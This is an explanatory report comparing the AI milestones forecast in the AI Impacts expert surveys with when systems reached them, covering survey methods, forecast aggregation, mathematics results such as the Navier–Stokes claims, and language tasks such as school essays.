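# AI milestones in the AI Impacts expert surveys: when researchers expected them and when they were reached

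## What the surveys asked and how a milestone is judged early or late

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, worked with academic collaborators to survey machine learning researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In these surveys, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, most of the forecasts were of when AI would be able to do specific tasks, or milestones, such as folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, writing a school history essay that would earn a high grade, beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, or proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. A few were of when machines would outperform people at every task or in every occupation.

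It is too early to check those last forecasts, since most of their probability lies decades away. But in 2016 the respondents also gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, and that period ended in the summer of 2026. Readers can therefore check how well these researchers forecast AI before relying on their longer-term predictions.

### The three surveys

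*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, which ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016. The researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences, a random half of the pool, because another survey team had the other half. In 2023 the organisers added four more venues (ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR), offered everyone $50, and got 2,778 responses.

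No respondent saw the whole list of milestones. In 2016, each milestone received between 24 answers (StarCraft) and 52 (working out the physical laws of a virtual world). In 2023, each respondent was given four milestones, which produced about 250 answers per milestone. Because the 2016 samples were small, a difference of a year or so between two forecasts from that survey probably means little.

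Respondents differed somewhat from non-respondents. In 2016 they had fewer citations on average than a sample of non-respondents (about 2,740 against 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1), though neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level AI. In 2023 researchers from industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. The shortage of industry researchers may matter more here, because the milestone questions depend on what the richest laboratories could do, and people in industry presumably know more about that.

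The test in those questions is whether a task is "feasible". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the two later surveys, defines a task as feasible when at least one of the "best resourced labs" could, if it wanted, get a system to do it with under a year's work. Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. The test does not require a product, a customer or a low price. The 2017 paper used the word without printing a definition, but the task questions changed only by minor edits between 2016 and 2022, so it seems fair to apply the same test to all three surveys.

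The two general questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appears only in the HLMI question.

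The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents the general forecasts of all three surveys side by side. The table also includes the samples.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May to June | June to August | October |
| Venues | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | six venues |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 18,459 |
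| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Milestones | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Two of these figures appear elsewhere with slightly different values. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059, which became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning. For the 2016 survey's FAOL date, the journal article gives 2136 and the preprint gives 2138. The 2017 paper gives 122 years from 2016, or 2138.

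### From three answers to a 50% year

Every timing question asked for three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two ways. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given the probabilities and supply the years. The 2022 form from AI Impacts (2022) asks how many years will pass until there is a small chance (10%), a roughly even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%). In the fixed-years framing, respondents are given the years and estimate how likely the task is to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the 2017 paper lists 10, 25 and 50). In the two later surveys, a random half of the respondents got each framing and kept it throughout.

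Fixed-years respondents give later dates, although the two framings logically sample the same beliefs. In 2016, AI Impacts found that respondents asked when HLMI would have an even chance of arriving gave a median of 40 years, while those asked how likely it was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which framing produces better forecasts, so they combined the two with equal weight.

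The combination works through curves. For each respondent the analysts look for a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, giving the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years. They use the cumulative gamma distribution, a flexible family with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. With a shape of 2, for instance, the curve is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ)

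A larger *θ* stretches the curve to the right, making every date later. The analysts fit each curve by least squares, choosing the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the respondent's three stated probabilities. They then average the heights of all the curves at each future date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the resulting curve the aggregate forecast. The 50% year is the date at which this curve crosses 50%.

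An invented milestone with three respondents shows the steps. Ann and Ben answer the fixed-probabilities version of the question, and Cleo answers the fixed-years version. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 fits each person's answers to within one percentage point, so the three curves differ only in scale.

| | Answers | Scale θ | Own 50% point | Chance by year 10 | Chance by year 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
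| Ann | 10% in 2 years, 50% in 6, 90% in 14 | 3.6 | 6 years | 77% | 89% |
| Ben | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 15, 90% in 35 | 9 | 15 years | 31% | 44% |
| Cleo | 10% by year 10, 30% by year 20, 75% by year 50 | 18.5 | 31 years | 10% | 17% |
| Average | | | | 39% | 50% |

The averaged curve crosses 50% at 13.5 years. Had the three answered in mid-2016, the 50% year would fall at the end of 2029.

The combined 50% point of 13.5 years is earlier than the middle respondent's own figure (15 years) and well before the mean of the three figures (about 17). By then Ann is close to certain, which offsets much of Cleo's doubt. If a fourth respondent answered "never" and that answer were entered as 100 million years, as the 2023 team did, it would effectively add a flat line at zero and move the 50% point to about 21.6 years. An aggregate 50% year therefore depends on when the typical respondent expects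 the event, how confident people are, and how sceptics express their doubt.

The method is least reliable for milestones that people expected soon. The earliest date in the fixed-years framing is ten years out, so a respondent who thought a task was three years away could not say so directly. Suppose she answers 90% by year 10, 99% by year 20 and 100% by year 50. The best-fitting gamma curve then puts her 50% point at 3 years. If she rounds the 99% up to 100%, curves with 50% points anywhere from about five years upward fit almost equally well, and the fitted date depends largely on where the software stops searching. Some of the shortest forecasts of 2016, such as 3 years for beating people at new levels of Angry Birds and 3.6 years for winning the World Series of Poker, may partly result from this.

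### Two sets of 2016 forecasts

The 2016 forecasts have been published with two different numbers for the same milestone. The 2017 paper gives the aggregate 50% point, which is 9.6 years for the high-school essay and 33.8 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The other numbers, 7 years for the essay and 35 for the Putnam, are raw medians from the fixed-probabilities framing. A raw median here is the middle answer among the people who gave a year for a 50% chance. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI Narrow AI task forecast timeline* (2017) is an interactive chart of median dates for each task, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also gives a raw median for HLMI, 2057, where the aggregate is 2061.

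The two sets of figures differ for two reasons. First, raw medians leave out the fixed-years respondents, who tend to give later dates, and that by itself makes the raw figure earlier, as with the essay and HLMI. Second, a median ignores how confident each respondent is, while the average of curves gives more weight to confident people, as Ann showed. This may be why the raw figure is later for the Putnam question, though it could also be noise, since only 45 people answered that question in 2016. If about half of them got each framing, the raw median is the middle answer of some 22 people.

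The choice between the raw median and the aggregate can change whether a milestone counts as early or late. For essay writing, the raw median of 7 years from mid-2016 falls in mid-2023, and the aggregate of 9.6 years falls around the start of 2026. If a system first wrote an adequate essay in 2024, the milestone would be late by the raw median and early by the aggregate.

From here on, a forecast means the aggregate 50% year unless the text says otherwise. The aggregate uses every respondent's answers, and Grace and colleagues computed it in much the same way for all three surveys. It also comes with a full curve, which gives the chance respondents assigned to any date, not only the 50% year. The years run from the date of the survey. The forecast dates for the 20 milestones with forecasts of ten years or less had passed by the end of June 2026. One more milestone, explaining a game-playing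 machine's moves to a layman, had a forecast of 10.2 years, which fell within about three months after that. The other eleven have 50% years between 2027 and 2059.

### Judging a milestone

Each milestone gets one of three verdicts. It is *met as worded* if public evidence shows a system satisfying every condition in the question. It is *met in part* if a system has done the core of the task but some stated condition is unmet or untested. Otherwise it is *not shown*, which means only that there is no adequate public evidence.

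Whether a milestone has been reached often depends on the conditions attached to it. The Go milestone, for example, is to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. Grace and colleagues added for context that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human and still fail the milestone because it trained on too many games.

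Other conditions require judgment. The essay, for example, must "receive high grades". In a comment on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, an online post that checked the 2016 task forecasts one by one, a reader gave a sample essay by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 "a 5 - maybe a 6", not quite a high mark. She added that one essay did not settle the question. The post's author replied that the next model, GPT-4, probably did meet the criteria, but left it out because it fell outside the post's rules. However the verdicts are defined, reasonable judges could disagree about a few milestones.

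This report dates each milestone by its *demonstration date*, the date of the first public evidence that a system did the task. The respondents instead forecast when a top laboratory could do the task with less than a year's work. If a laboratory starts such a project in January and succeeds in November, the task was already feasible in January. A task is therefore normally feasible before it is demonstrated, by up to a year, or by more if nobody tried right away or the laboratory kept its result private.

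A task becomes feasible before anyone demonstrates it publicly, so a demonstration before the 50% year proves that the task was feasible in time, probably by some margin. The lack of a demonstration is less conclusive. It is strong evidence that a task was not yet feasible where laboratories compete hard and publish quickly, but weak evidence in a case like Angry Birds, where a win would bring a large laboratory little money or prestige.

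A milestone is *early* if a system met it before the 50% year, *late* if the 50% year passed before any system met it (even if one did later), and *pending* if no system has met it and the 50% year is still to come. Each label applies to a particular survey. The organisers asked about all 32 original milestones again in 2022 and 2023, whether or not they thought AI had already reached them, so one milestone can have three 50% years and be early against one and late against another.

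An early milestone does not show that the forecasters were wrong, because a forecast that gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2026 gives it the same chance of arriving later. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 50% chance happen half the time, so in the long run about half of the milestones should arrive before her 50% years. With 32 independent milestones, a calibrated forecaster would see 16 early arrivals on average, and between 11 and 21 about 95% of the time. But the milestones are far from independent. One general advance, such as better language models, can make the essay, translation and question-answering tasks achievable together, so even a lopsided count could come from a single surprise.

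Counting early arrivals before all the 50% years have passed is also misleading. In 2026, a milestone with a 50% year of 2050 can only be early or pending, so any such milestone that has been reached counts as early, however good the forecasters were. It is fairer to compare outcomes with the probability that the aggregate curve gave for the milestone being reached by the date of checking. In the invented example, the three respondents' aggregate curve gave a 39% chance by year 10. If the event had happened by then, it would count as early, even though an event with that probability should not be very surprising.

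Adding up such probabilities over many milestones gives the number expected by a given date. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* puts the number the experts had expected by the time of writing at nine, and the number reached at ten. These totals are close, but they could also be close if the respondents had predicted dates far too late for some kinds of task and far too early for others, which is a reason to go through the milestones by kind before scoring them together.

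## Mathematics: the Putnam competition, publishable theorems and unsolved problems

In the 2016 survey, the two milestones with the latest predicted dates were both in mathematics. Respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2050 and of routinely proving theorems fit for a top journal by 2059. The 2023 survey added a third mathematics milestone, solving a long-standing open problem, and respondents gave it the latest date of all 39 tasks.

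| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 (33.8 years) | 2033 or earlier |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 (43.4 years) | 2045 (22 years) |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem | not asked | 2050 (27 years) |

The 2033 date for the Putnam in the table is an upper limit, because Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to be more than ten years away, and the Putnam is not among them.

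In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. This claim is relevant to all three milestones.

### What OpenAI says its agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

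Here *u* is the velocity at each point and moment, *p* is the pressure, *ν* is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid on the left side. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity counteracts blowup by smoothing out the motion. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but nobody could show whether they always remain smooth.

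Clay's official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that flows stay smooth when no outside force acts on them. Versions C and D state that some flow breaks down, and they allow a smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern a fluid whose motion repeats in every direction.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims proofs of C and D. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The total energy stays finite, which is possible because a small region holds little fluid. For example, if a blob of fluid becomes half as wide and twice as fast, its volume falls by a factor of eight while its energy per unit of volume rises by a factor of four, so its energy halves.

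The force is where the difficulty lies. Rearranging the first equation gives

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∆u

so anyone can write down a flow that blows up and then calculate the force that would drive it. Normally that force becomes infinite too, and the exercise proves nothing. OpenAI's agents had to find a flow in which the terms on the right grow very large but cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth.

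The work took less than a week. OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its best released model. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the new model to work on all the unsolved Millennium problems and a few others. The model ran as many agents that could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

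Nearly 100 of these agents first solved an easier related problem in about 50 hours. They found a blowup with no outside force in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached its result on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and verify it. OpenAI published the result on 8 September.

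The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion across all the problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost about $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. The surveys' definition of feasibility sets no limit on price, so an expensive proof still counts.

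### Who has checked the proof

The Lean software accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but that its importance still depended on further scrutiny.

With a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the problem Clay posed and that the paper contains the same proof as the code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported on 6 October that the paper and the code do not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct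 proofs.

If Hansen is right, the theorem is still proved, because one correct proof is enough. But then no machine has checked the proof that mathematicians have been trying to read since September, and it could contain an error.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* raised a different doubt, about whether a blowup under an outside force meets Clay's terms. Version C of Clay's problem allows a smooth outside force, which answers that doubt. The article also took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company was unsure. This is a guess about motives, since OpenAI gave no reason, and a company in the middle of a dispute over credit might well choose not to claim the money.

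A blowup without any force would be a stronger result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed one in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Their fluid has to start with some smooth motion, because a fluid at rest with no force on it stays at rest. If the two are right, they have also proved version C by another route, because a force of zero is a smooth force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside the team had checked the claim. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* added on 25 November that the team had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. The same article counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved since 2000.

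OpenAI's September result is probably correct, judging by the Lean code and Hansen's reading of it. But the argument has not yet been worked through and accepted by many specialists.

### "Without more input from humans"

The milestone requires a system to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium problems, and "solve one without more input from humans", so a correct proof that needed further human input does not qualify. By OpenAI's own account, its staff stepped in several times.

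| What OpenAI's staff did | Does the wording allow it? |
|---|---|
| Gave the agents the open Millennium problems and a few others | Yes, the task starts with a list |
| Gave different versions of each problem to different groups | Probably, if they did it at the start |
| Moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and put that result in their prompts | No |
| Switched the agents to a further trained model during the run | Unclear, since this changes the system and says nothing about the problem |
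| Encouraged groups to try a variety of approaches | No, if this came after the start |
| Used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best insights and pass them on | No, if people decided when to do it |

The last of these may have mattered most, because the group that found the solution had received such guidance. Quanta Magazine described the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, which is hard to reconcile with "without more input".

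The strict reading seems better, because the question does not say "mathematical input". The staff judged which problem looked promising, where to put the computing power and when to share notes, and deciding which problem on a list is ripe for solving is a large part of what a research mathematician does. If "input" means mathematical ideas, the condition may be satisfied. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the staff were managing the work without contributing mathematics.

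The respondents, though, were forecasting feasibility within a year. OpenAI could probably have built a system that does this managing by itself. A coordinating agent could attempt both to choose the problem with the best early results and to circulate summaries, and the staff already used an agent for the summaries. This suggests that the milestone was close by September 2026, but nobody has publicly shown such a system working on a problem of this size, so it can't be counted as met on this basis.

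The Euler result might fit the milestone's wording more closely than the famous one. OpenAI mentions no human steering between the first prompt and the solution, but its account of that run is short and may omit any steering that occurred. It is also arguable whether the problem belongs on the list, because it had long been unsolved but OpenAI put it among its "easier" problems.

Buckmaster has raised another question about human input, namely where the ideas came from. He and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, building on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted. They made heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and kept putting their drafts into Codex. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions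 and got no answer.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but does not rule this out. It also says the results differ, because the pair's blowup was for the Euler equations with an outside force and its agents' was for the equations without one. (The Next Web reversed the two.) Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the larger problem of whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools on unpublished discoveries.

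The dispute matters less for the milestone than for credit. Every such system learns from human mathematics, and the milestone's wording restricts only what people add after handing over the list. The dispute would matter if the agents had in effect started with a partial solution, because the problem would then have been closer to solved than it appeared. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine the training data to check.

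This milestone is *met in part*: a system did the core of the task on 8 September 2026, but the full wording has not yet been met. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2050, 24 years after that demonstration.

### Theorems for top journals

The publishable-theorems milestone looks similar but is more demanding, because a system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove". Only 31 people answered this question in 2016, so the exact figure of 43.4 years deserves little weight, but the milestone's place at the bottom of the list probably reflects what researchers believed.

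The results are clearly important. A blowup for Navier–Stokes would interest any mathematics journal, and further claims followed within weeks. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and released the model's output for both. The Kakeya conjecture is related to how little area a thin needle can sweep out while rotating, and mathematicians had previously proved it only up to three dimensions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely believed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve a certain problem.

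A third announcement that day concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces of physics. Solving the Millennium problem requires showing that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. It invited five outside physicists to judge the proof, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The physicists confirmed that the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem.

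Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone". The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution to that problem is still far off.

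It is less certain whether a top journal would publish these proofs as they stand. Journals require an argument that a referee can follow, as well as a true theorem. OpenAI's text on Yang–Mills is 1,147 pages long and was still unreleased in mid-November. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October criticised the laboratories for keeping details secret. Hindustan Times described the papers flooding the field as almost impenetrable to human readers.

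Other mathematicians are willing to trust the software. On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the full argument in Lean. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told *The New York Times* that there was a 98 or 99% chance that the proof was correct. Alpöge says he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

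Hindustan Times wrote on 22 November that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified that proof. Three days later, it wrote that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The two reports could both be accurate if the specialists confirmed only that the code runs and contains no gaps.

The disagreement is partly over what a proof is for. Until recently, mathematicians could be sure of a proof only if somebody understood it, so they did not have to choose between certainty and understanding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided in September, with some excited and others worried that such systems would weaken human understanding and effort. The word "today" in the milestone favours the older standard, because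 a respondent in 2016 would have had in mind a paper that human referees could read and accept. A laboratory with a correct proof can presumably get it into that form, but any help from people would count against "autonomously".

"Routinely" is harder to judge because laboratories announce their successes but seldom their failures. In September, OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem and solved one, plus the Euler problem. Staff moved agents off the other problems partway through, so a fair success rate cannot be calculated from the run. The October results show that September's success was not just luck, but they do not establish how often a system succeeds on a typical research question, which is what "routinely" seems to mean.

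The steering of the Navier–Stokes run, described above, bears on whether the AI worked "autonomously". The Riemann proof involved more steering, as Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me".

None of these results meets the last condition, that the system also generate the theorems. People had posed the Navier–Stokes, Yang–Mills and Riemann problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis long before any model worked on them. The natural reading of the condition is that the system should come up with a new statement that mathematicians find worth publishing, and then prove it. That requires judging what is interesting, which people had already done for these famous problems. The agents must have formulated many intermediate statements on the way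 to their proofs, but counting those would stretch the wording.

This milestone is also *met in part*. By 8 September 2026 at the latest, AI systems had proved theorems important enough for the best journals. It remains doubtful that they do so "routinely" or "autonomously", and there is no good public evidence that they generate the theorems themselves. The milestone as worded is therefore pending, but its core, proving such theorems, was reached about 33 years earlier than the 2016 forecast and 19 years earlier than the 2023 forecast.

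Respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove theorems routinely five years before it solved a long-standing problem, but the order seems to be reversed. This makes sense in hindsight, because a famous open problem has an exact statement and needs to be proved only once, and a laboratory may be willing to spend millions of dollars on the attempt. Regularly producing good theorems also requires choosing the questions, and nobody can check by machine whether a question was worth asking.

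### The Putnam competition

The Putnam milestone is to "perform as well as the best human entrants". Contestants have six hours to solve twelve problems and must write full proofs. The survey question sets no limit on time or computing power, and it leaves open whether a proof in Lean is acceptable. A system that needed three days to complete the exam could arguably pass, though "perform as well as" suggests conditions closer to the contest's.

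Unlike open problems, Putnam problems have solutions that appear online soon after each contest and may be in the training data of later models. A convincing test would therefore use an exam newer than the model's training data, have graders apply the contest's own scale, and compare the score with the best human score on the same exam.

The natural candidates for dating the Putnam milestone exactly are the results of DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on the 2024 exam and AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, on the 2025 exam. The verdict here is based on research results from 2026 instead of graded Putnam scripts, so it is provisional and gives only the latest date by which the milestone could have been reached.

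By September 2026 OpenAI had a model that could settle questions on which specialists had been stuck for decades. Putnam problems are far shorter, and are meant to be solvable by a talented student in an afternoon. So with a year and an unlimited budget, OpenAI could very likely have matched the best of those students.

It is still an inference. In research, a system can fail on most of its attempts and publish the one that works, whereas a contestant has to solve nearly every problem and loses marks for small gaps. A system could solve one hard problem and still make mistakes on the next. Lean removes much of this risk, because a system can check each proof before submitting it and try again if the check fails.

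On this evidence, the Putnam milestone is at least *met in part*, but the comparison with human entrants still has to be established. The milestone became feasible by September 2026 at the latest, more than 23 years before the 2016 survey's 50% year. A properly graded result from 2024 or 2025 would extend that lead by a year or two and could raise the verdict to *met as worded*. The exact date matters more for the 2023 forecast, whose 50% year could be anywhere up to 2033, so the size of any lead over that forecast is unknown.

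## Answering questions, translating and writing a school essay

Respondents in 2016 expected most of the language milestones within about ten years, so even very surprising progress could make them arrive only a few years early. Whether and when several of these milestones were reached also depends on the meaning of words such as "better" or "plagiarism".

| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | Median answer in the 2022 survey | 50% year in the 2023 survey |
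|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily searchable factoid questions | 2023 (7.2 years) | 2026 or 2027 | 2028 or earlier |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 (9.8 years) | 2027 | 2028 or earlier |
| Answer questions without definite answers | 2026 (10 years) | 2032 | 2028 or earlier |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2026 (9.6 years) | 2025 | 2028 or earlier |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual | 2024 (8 years) | 2027 | 2028 or earlier |
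| Translate speech learned from subtitled films | 2026 (10 years) | 2028 | 2028 or earlier |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | 2033 (16.6 years) | 2032 | 2033 or earlier |

The 2022 column gives raw medians, which the writer Scott Alexander listed for all 32 tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*. They are not directly comparable with the aggregate forecasts in the other two columns.

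The 2023 dates are upper limits because Grace and colleagues plotted the results for these tasks without printing the numbers. They did report at least an even chance that AI could fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) by 2028. Their chart orders tasks from soonest to latest, and six of these seven come before fine-tuning. The essay is second on the chart, after writing simple Python code.

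### The school essay

For this milestone, a system must produce a history essay good enough to "receive high grades" at a high school, and plagiarism detectors must not flag it. The survey's example question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. The median forecasts in 2016, as listed by Levermore (2023), were a 10% chance that AI could do this within two years and a 90% chance within fifteen.

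OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its first essays got mixed marks. One teacher gave two of its history essays 9 out of 20 or lower. The teacher mentioned earlier gave an answer to the whaling question a 5 or a 6 on a nine-point scale for pupils aged 14 to 16. She liked the structure and grammar but wanted more critical analysis and historical detail. Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor at Northern Michigan University, told *The New York Times* in January 2023 that the best paper in his class had turned out to be ChatGPT's work. It was a university essay on the morality of burqa bans, and the student may have helped with it.

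Levermore, whose post on the 2016 forecasts is described earlier, judged the essay milestone unmet as of February 2023. This seems right on the evidence he had. He published on 1 March, and OpenAI released GPT-4 thirteen days later. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 5, the top mark, on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take for university credit.

Two essays make up 40% of that exam, and the rest is multiple-choice and short-answer questions. A 5 therefore does not prove that the essays were excellent, though it would be hard to get with weak ones. GPT-4 scored only 2 on each of the two Advanced Placement English exams, so its essays were not equally good in every subject. Stronger evidence came in June 2024, when a team led by Peter Scarfe at the University of Reading reported submitting GPT-4's answers to undergraduate psychology exams under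 invented names. The markers gave these answers higher grades on average than those of real students, and failed to detect 94% of them. The exams were in psychology, but first-year to third-year university work is held to a higher standard than a school essay.

Alexander's table dates the milestone to 2023, which fits GPT-4. He says the 2016 respondents were "exactly right", because their median answer for the essay was also 2023. But AI reached the essay milestone almost three years earlier than the aggregate forecast predicted.

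### What counts as passing a plagiarism detector

In 2016 plagiarism detectors compared an essay with a large store of web pages, books and earlier student work, and flagged passages that matched. An essay by a language model usually passes easily, because the model composes new sentences. It can fail if the model reproduces a passage it has memorised, but a laboratory could check for this before handing in the essay.

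AI-text detectors have no original to compare the essay with, so they use its style, such as how predictable each word is, to estimate whether a model wrote it. Hardly any existed in 2016, because few people had machine-written essays to catch. By the 2023 survey, schools could buy one product that checked for both plagiarism and AI-written text. Respondents that year may therefore have taken "plagiarism detectors" to mean a harder test than respondents did in 2016.

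The condition was probably about copying, since the appendix of Grace and colleagues calls the task writing high-grade, unique essays "without plagiarizing". A student who hands in an essay that a model composed from scratch as their own is being dishonest, but the survey question is only about the text.

Including AI detectors would also make the milestone hard to judge, because detectors miss some AI-written texts and wrongly flag some human ones. By OpenAI's own figures, the detector it released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if a class handed in 30 essays, 10 of them written by a model, the detector would flag about 2.6 of the model's essays and 1.8 of the students', so around 40% of the flagged essays would be the students' own work. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

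Later detectors may be much better. If a new detector catches essays that passed last year's, the milestone would go from met to unmet even though the AI hadn't changed. The feasibility test partly solves this problem, because a laboratory could spend some of its year training the model to avoid a particular detector.

If the condition is about copying, the essay milestone is *met as worded* and was demonstrated in March 2023. *Met in part* is also a fair rating if the same experiment must both grade history essays and run them through a detector. A more cautious dating, based on the Reading result, is June 2024, which is still earlier than researchers forecast in 2016.

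### ChatGPT and the 2022 survey

The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). ChatGPT was released 17 weeks later. Alexander reports that three judges found ChatGPT had reached five new milestones, and that respondents had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

Those numbers match five rows of his table. Three are the question-answering tasks, with median forecasts of 2026 or 2027 for factoid questions, 2027 for open-ended ones and 2032 for questions without definite answers. The other two are sorting long lists of numbers and explaining a machine's moves in a computer game. The essay is not among the five, which is consistent with Levermore's view that ChatGPT had not yet earned high grades.

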